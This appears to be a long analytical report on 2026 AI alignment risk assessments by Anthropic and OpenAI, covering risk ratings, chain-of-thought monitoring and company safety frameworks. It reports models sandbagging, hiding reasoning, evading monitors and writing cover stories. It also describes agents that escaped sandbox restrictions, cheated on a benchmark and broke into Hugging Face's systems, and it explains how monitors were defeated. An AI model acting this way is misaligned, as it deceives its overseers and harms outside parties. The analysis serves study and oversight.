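Developers should expect most of these as models improve. A more capable misaligned model is more likely to pass an assessment, so a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is aligned. In the worked example, a pass provided almost no evidence of alignment once a misaligned model could recognise the test.

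The argument from experience also weakens. The clean records of earlier models are reassuring only if misalignment in those models would have been detected. If Anthropic doubted that, it would have to raise its starting probability of misalignment as well as give the test less weight. The other two claims therefore depend on the claim about hiding, although Anthropic presents all three as a combined body of evidence.

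Anthropic relied on controls to guard against any misalignment that might remain. It argued that its internal monitoring and security would probably catch an ambitious plan, because Opus 4.6 plans poorly without visible reasoning. Staff also reviewed code before adding it to shared systems. For outside customers, Anthropic had no sabotage monitoring beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems.

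### Mythos Preview: better behaviour, higher risk

By April 2026 Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Mythos Preview was a larger step up in capability than previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. It was now only moderately confident that the model could not hide a misaligned goal. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the rate of completing side tasks undetected had risen from about 0% to 3.8%. When told to attempt only what it could finish unseen, the model tried only one side task and succeeded about 35% of the time.

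Those rates are still low, and the model could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. But some of its low scores might have been deliberate. It did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping the password and at performing an action at a set low rate, which surprised Anthropic because the model is more capable. In one transcript from a different test, it deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic thought systematic sandbagging unlikely but could not rule it out.

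The audit also failed to detect a model that researchers had trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. This comes close to the last of the February warning signs. Anthropic replies that nothing in its current use of models would trigger the behaviour, and that its monitoring did detect the bugs. But when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, the best strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic relies partly on models not knowing where the weaknesses are.

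A technical error that Anthropic disclosed in April meant that a premise of its February argument had been partly false when published. The February report said that Anthropic did not train models in ways that would directly push their written reasoning towards any particular form. But the error let the software that assigned rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the text less useful for detecting bad intentions. Anthropic does not know how much difference the error made.

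Another concern was that a model may recognise when it is being tested. According to reports of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of test transcripts. If a misaligned model recognised 29% of tests in the worked example, passing one test would cut the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 5.3%, compared with 3.3% if it never recognised a test. However, suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, Mythos Preview became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Anthropic relies mainly on records of real work inside the company, which involves no tests. Such work is less varied than a set of tests, so it may never include the unusual situation in which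 a model misbehaves.

Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but it wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic was also not aware of how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it.

Anthropic called this model its best-aligned so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so those clients may be in greater danger.

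Invented figures for the bookkeeping model show how this works. Suppose an old version makes 1,000 payments a month and breaks a spending rule in one of every 100. A clerk catches most of the damage, so each breach costs £50, for a total of £500 a month. The new version breaks a rule in only one of every 1,000 payments. Because it is so reliable, the firm lets it make 20,000 payments a month with little checking, and each breach now costs £500. The 20 breaches cost £10,000 a month, twenty times the old loss, even though the rate of breaches has fallen by nine-tenths.

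The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's reassuring figures. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its rule-breaking, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses (two in a million). The size of the risk also depends on the number of responses and the harm each could do. And the rate includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

### From "very low" to "low"

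In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The assessment included Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had no plans to release. A model kept inside the company can still pose this kind of risk. In February Anthropic had expected a substantial share of sabotage risk to come from its own use of its models, because it often gives them their most powerful access internally first.

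The August argument is more formal. Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in a few. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but does not see how anyone could measure its terms. The formula does make the comparison with mountain guides more exact, since the probability can fall while the expected harm grows.

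Anthropic's argument now begins with the claim that the model cannot act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without this one. thezvi thinks the claim is probably still true but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise as tests. Anthropic also acknowledges a concern that it may have misjudged how strong its models' covert abilities are.

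Anthropic also depends on noticing when something goes wrong. According to thezvi, models in one of its evaluations had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The models did not need to hide this because nobody was looking, and Anthropic discovered it only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" estimate of misalignment risk. It chose "low" because it had become less certain, while thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium". Axios reported that Anthropic was also less confident about Model 2's abilities than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

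### Measurements or judgements

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating of misalignment or sabotage risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

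Anthropic's risk ratings are judgements. Some of the evidence behind them is measured, such as the 18% on SHADE-Arena, but Anthropic has no rule for converting it into a rating. It also does not attach probabilities to "very low" or "low", so readers cannot tell how much the risk grew between April and August. In June, Anthropic corrected an editing mistake in the summary of its safety document for Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section had "very low". Readers could not have worked out from the published evidence which rating was right.

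Anthropic also has an interest in how it rates its own models. In its February report on all its models, it used the low ratings to support its conclusion that the benefits to society of continuing to develop and release AI outweighed the downsides. A "medium" rating would have made that conclusion harder to defend.

Even so, a judgement published with its reasons is much more useful than a bare assurance. METR could object to particular steps in the pilot because Anthropic had written them down. Readers can compare the February list of warning signs with what happened later, and they know about the missed audit and the reward error only because Anthropic disclosed them. Bowman and colleagues also credit the pilot with prompting changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

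thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports and came to value them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Publication does not make the author independent, however, and Anthropic withholds some of the evidence from the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but by thezvi's account it had not done so.

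## OpenAI's chief scientist on unsolved alignment

Anthropic rates the danger from its models' goals as low. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given no such rating and is blunter about what remains unsolved. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Scaling means training models with ever more computing power. He published the essay on September 6, 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and almost seven weeks after it disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems.

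### Goals and values

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone sets it. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, the situation is unfamiliar, or someone is trying to manipulate it.

Suppose a manager tells the bookkeeping model to pay a supplier by Friday, but the payment needs a second signature from a colleague who is on holiday. A model with only goal alignment might find the colleague's saved password and sign, while a model with value alignment would report that the payment will be late. Pachocki accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment is blurry, because pursuing a goal properly includes working out what the person wants, and a manager probably wouldn't want a forged signature.

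He considers value alignment more important in the long term, and he wants it to hold whether or not a model believes people are supervising it. That condition is very hard to check, since a model may treat any test as supervision.

### No theory of generalisation

Generalisation is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations it was not trained on. Pachocki calls it the fundamental challenge of alignment and describes two ways developers try to manage it.

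One approach is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with written principles and adjusts the reward. This works well in the average case, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. The other approach is to build on the text the model first learns from, for example by adding documents that encourage aligned behaviour. But later training on very hard tasks can teach the model motivated reasoning. Its thoughts still sound principled, but it bends them to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks another developer's model probably did this in recent cybersecurity incidents.

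Pachocki writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models improve. He therefore says that being able to check whether alignment training has worked is arguably even more important than the training methods.

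### The Hugging Face incident

Pachocki's main example of failed generalisation is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, and attributed it to an AI agent. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

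OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, using a difficult benchmark and reduced safeguards. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Agents that were stuck on their tasks bypassed both restrictions, shared what they found and looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part.

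The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Pachocki infers from this that the agents' values had carried over only in part. They followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent proposed sending a dataset's owner a polite email to ask for access. Another agent objected to the email on ethical grounds, although the group was already attacking other companies' systems. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called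 it unethical and refused to join in.

The agents may also have generalised quite accurately from bad lessons. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. On this reading, the model's conduct in July resembled behaviour that training had rewarded. OpenAI also found in a later test that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer would meet such behaviour. Neither point weakens Pachocki's argument much, because without a theory of generalisation OpenAI could not have worked out beforehand which lessons would carry over into the test.

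### Why OpenAI monitors written reasoning

To check its models, OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Much of a modern model's ability comes from working through problems in writing. If developers reward only the result and never grade the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep signs of bad intent out of it.

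Pachocki says that OpenAI saw this potential as soon as it developed reasoning models. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users, mainly so that the reasoning would not, in the long term, come under pressure to look good. A secondary motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning.

The July incident suggests how useful such monitoring can be. The agents often wrote about what they were doing, and one described an attack as "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. But OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. Staff can also fail to act on a warning. In late May,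 an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance.

### Why the method is losing reliability

Pachocki writes that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing." He gives three reasons, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements relevant to two of them.

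His first reason is that models no longer reason in private, but alternate between thinking, using tools and writing to people or other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages because customers will read them or programs will act on them. This blurs the line between the text developers grade and the text they leave alone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, so this may not explain the changes it found in that model.

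Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI measured this by giving models ordinary test questions and a rule about how to think, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. Failure to obey is reassuring, because a model that struggles with such rules would probably also struggle to disguise its thoughts. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared passages of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-5.5 obeyed the rule in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

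In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told each model to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 discussed the odd instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and then gave the correct answer. The passage would not have shown a monitor how Astra reached that answer.

The example also illustrates Pachocki's last reason, that models can do more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without it, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, but Astra already tends to write less reasoning than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing before it acts.

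OpenAI also tested monitoring directly by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done in a task, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent ones that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. When the monitor could see only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. The gap was mostly due to the brevity of Astra's reasoning and narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in some tests. For instance, when a patient's stated opinion swayed Astra's answer to a health question, Astra's reasoning could present the answer as independently derived.

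OpenAI then told the models to carry out sabotage in a copy of its own systems and hide what they had done. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor that could also see its actions, but it sometimes kept OpenAI's working monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. This is hard to catch from actions alone because deliberate failure looks like inability.

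Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to hide something, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. In some cases, though, Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew one was present. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside innocent-looking text, so a monitor still has a chance to read a harmful plan that is too complicated for Astra to carry out without writing it down.

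### Better aligned and harder to monitor

Pachocki also says Astra is "significantly better aligned" than Sol. This is compatible with the decline in monitoring, because a model can tend to behave better even when others can detect less of what it does.

Invented figures for the bookkeeping model show how the two can diverge. Suppose the old version falsifies ten entries a year, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches nine. The new version falsifies only five, but it writes out less of its reasoning, and the monitor catches two. The new version is better aligned because it falsifies half as many entries, but the number that go uncaught has risen from one to three. The firm sees only what the monitor catches, so it would see a drop from nine to two and overestimate the improvement.

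In OpenAI's headline comparison, Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding work (34 against 73). But OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative, so some of the drop could reflect weaker detection.

Other tests are less vulnerable to this, because OpenAI scored them on what the models did:

| Test, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
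|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden system planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot simply have learned them. These differences are too large to dismiss, and shorter reasoning does not explain them, though Astra recognizing the tests might explain part of them. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol, but it mentioned being tested in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings.

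The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra still behaved badly when given hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, much as in the July incident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers, a kind of manipulation the July agents had declined to use. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute does not know whether it would do the same in reality. Still, the better results on OpenAI's tests did not carry over to every similar situation.

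OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that better alignment matters more than weaker monitoring. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring. OpenAI promises not to let monitoring decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it has not said what the limit is.

### Calls to slow down

Pachocki concludes that confidence in safety has to limit scaling. He hopes that developers will commonly slow down voluntarily until they share mandatory safety standards. His assessment of the industry is a judgement, like Anthropic's risk ratings. He doesn't specify how good alignment and monitoring would have to be, and he knows OpenAI's unpublished evidence much better than he can know its competitors'.

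Pachocki also argues for speed, saying that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other people's AI. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That is a little unfair, since defenders often do need tools as good as the attackers'. The bigger problem is that Pachocki wants the defensive AI to be aligned, which he says nobody has achieved to a sufficient degree.

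Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published a similar appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12. He argues that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this a real reversal. Amodei thinks a well-known call for a pause in 2023 came too early, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI systems are now helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

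He writes that a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As in the mountain-guide argument, the harm grows with capability even if the model's goals get no worse. In 2025 Amodei had doubted that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, and had expected interpretability to be the most likely source of it. He was instead persuaded by evidence from a break-in.

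Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admits "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Stephen Downes (2026) doubts that Amodei's proposals match the danger he describes. Downes cites Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also backed a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

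In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development. They were warning about what might happen and made no claim about any particular model.

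A later report on staff opinion goes further, but its sourcing is weaker. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. They say the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive cover story for the monitors. They also describe arguments over whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

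The claim about hidden reasoning fits the trend OpenAI measured in Astra, but nobody has published the tests behind the claim. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed the sources' description of the models.

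### What the two companies concede

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How models work | Amodei (2025): developers cannot explain the mechanisms that training produces | Pachocki: researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot fully describe the whole |
| Behaviour in new settings | Risk report (February 2026): no known way to fully rule out misalignment confined to situations nobody studied | Pachocki: no satisfactory theory of generalisation |
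| Ability to monitor | Risk reports (2026): models may recognise tests without saying so, and covert ability has risen | OpenAI: Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, and Astra controls it far better |

The companies agree most closely in their admissions about how models work. This gap in understanding is also the least serious, because trustworthy tests could make up for it. The lack of a theory of generalisation is more serious, because without one, good behaviour in one setting is uncertain evidence of good behaviour in another. Developers could partly compensate by monitoring their models closely wherever they are used and intervening when something goes wrong.

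Monitoring is becoming less effective, which weakens that remedy. Developers never had a complete explanation of their models or a theory of generalisation, but they could read their models' reasoning fairly easily. OpenAI's figures show that this reasoning has become less informative from one model to the next. The figures also make this concession harder to dismiss as hype, an accusation Amodei says Anthropic has faced over its warnings. Pachocki thinks the decline may be reversible, and hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity, as some of Anthropic's monitors already do.

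## Company safety frameworks and the capability threshold

Companies that cannot verify a model's goals still have to decide whether to release it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve of them have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents set out which dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the company adds safeguards or holds a model back.

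### One threshold from start to finish

A company first chooses a harm to prevent, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. It works out what ability a model would need to cause that harm, or to help someone cause it, and makes that ability the threshold. It then tests its models and adds safeguards to any that have the ability. If the safeguards are inadequate, it delays or withholds the model's release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development in such cases as a common feature of companies' policies.

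OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

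GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had only preliminary results and expert opinion, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and tests.

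OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had enough evidence by September 1 to confirm the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file.

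OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and added monitors that could stop a task. It concluded that these measures were sufficient and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

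The tests left little doubt about Astra's ability. It is much harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through about one request in twelve, though other filters may catch some of those. When the current version of the framework appeared in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards specified no level of assurance.

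### The argument from inability

A threshold allows a company to release a weak model without knowing its goals. For a model to cause a particular harm on its own initiative, it must be able to do so, it must try, and the safeguards must fail. The probability of harm is therefore

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

Only the middle term depends on the model's goals. Nobody can measure it well, but it cannot be greater than 1. A company can assume the worst by setting it to 1 and still have an upper limit on the risk. If there is only a 0.1% chance that the model has the ability, the risk is at most 0.1%, however bad its goals are. Researchers call this an inability argument, and it lets a company rely on low capability instead of verified alignment.

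Suppose, again with invented figures, that a later model has a 90% chance of having the ability and that safeguards would fail 5% of the time. The upper limit rises to 4.5%. To get back to 0.1%, the company must either show that the model has less than about a 2.2% chance of trying, or improve the safeguards until they fail only about 0.11% of the time. The first option needs evidence about the model's goals, which developers admit they cannot yet verify. Researchers call the second option, which relies on the safeguards instead, a control argument.

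Capability thresholds also had practical advantages. A test of ability is relevant to both misuse and misalignment, because a model that can break into a bank can do so on a criminal's instructions or its own initiative. And a company can put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies this reasoning to misalignment, stating that when the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, a developer's case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to draw on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

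Low ability can stop being a good substitute for verified alignment. Suppose a firm trusts a bookkeeping model with its accounts because the invoices the model forges are so clumsy that a clerk spots every one. This would most obviously fail if a new version forged invoices well enough to fool the clerk.

The argument also fails if the model was forging badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. A low score from such a model shows inability only if the model was trying to do well, so an argument that was supposed to work whatever the model's goals now depends on the model having that goal.

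The firm may also have tested the wrong skill, since a model that cannot forge an invoice might still be able to delete the ledger. Or the firm might change the conditions that made the model's limited skill harmless. For example, if it dismisses the clerk who checks invoices, even clumsy forgeries will succeed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems accounts for this last problem because it includes how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, as well as its capabilities.

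OpenAI had rated the cyber ability of Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, High rather than Critical, its highest threshold. The break-in showed that a model below the Critical threshold can still do real damage and may be unsafe to leave unmonitored. The damage was far smaller than the catastrophes that threshold is meant to prevent, and the incident does not show that OpenAI set it in the wrong place.

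### Misalignment in five frameworks

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches the last threshold, even without evidence that it is misaligned, when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage.

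Anthropic promises that its risk reports will at that point describe the system's capabilities and propensities, the company's monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

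OpenAI's framework makes safeguards against misalignment depend on a model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists them with misuse safeguards and security controls as measures for models at the High level. AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misalignment when OpenAI uses models internally, which the previous version had barely mentioned, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. The scope of these safeguards was also unclear, which led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements and covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

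In Stelling and colleagues' study, Google DeepMind's framework covers the widest range of dangers. It approaches loss of control partly through "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out intermediate steps towards an aim. Those steps could include getting around human oversight. Instrumental reasoning is still a capability, since a model may be able to plan such steps without being inclined to take them.

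xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its August 2025 framework and set a limit on a propensity. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to state things they do not believe. A numerical limit makes it easy to see whether the company has kept its promise. But this limit is very lenient, and a model that recognises the test could pass it without being honest elsewhere.

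Meta's 2025 framework described detailed scenarios for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for a model that pursues unintended goals.

| Company and version | How misalignment enters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A threshold for ability, access and reliance, which leads to published risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | Safeguards for models that reach a High level of capability |
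| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Tests of the ability to reason around human control |
| xAI, August 2025 | A maximum rate of lying on one benchmark |
| Meta, 2025 | No threshold |

None of these frameworks treats a failure to confirm a model's goals as sufficient reason to act. Even Anthropic, whose framework addresses misalignment most directly, first assesses what the model could do.

### How twelve frameworks scored

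Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks with standards adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework did not mention to 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". In each group, one researcher made the first assessment and two others checked the scores for consistency.

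Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that copied the best provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved greatly by borrowing from their competitors.

Within risk treatment, companies did worst on assurance against loss of control, with scores from 0% to 30%. This category covers the evidence a company would offer that a model is safe if security and protections against misuse were not enough. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. One of the twelve, Cohere, explicitly excluded risks from autonomous AI, saying that studies of them lacked mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen.

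The study assesses what companies promise in their frameworks, and their practice may be better or worse. A company could also score well for committing to a process that turns out to work badly. The researchers deliberately set an ambitious benchmark. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

The scores for loss of control are especially hard to interpret because they partly reflect the state of the science. No reliable test for hidden goals exists, so no company can honestly promise one. But a company could still say in advance what evidence it would accept and what it would do if it could not get it, so the lack of a test does not excuse leaving this out.

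The ranking also predates a major revision of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version might score higher because it adds regular risk reports, or lower because it turns some firm commitments into recommendations.

### Why Mythos Preview and Astra were held back

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber capability, but the company gave cyber capability as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) recount in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic did not give alignment risk as the reason for limiting access, although it had rated that risk higher for this model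 than for previous ones.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that policymakers should pay more attention to what such a model might do without a malicious user. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute started Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage to see if it would continue. It did so at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly tried to hide what it was doing. In the institute's other tests, it did not start sabotage on its own. The results are therefore better evidence of how it might behave once sabotage is under way than of how often it would start it.

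Anthropic introduced one check on the model's behaviour, a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A day is very little time to look for problems that arise in long tasks.

Misalignment played a larger part in the decisions about Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once it had new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not announce that it had verified the model's goals.

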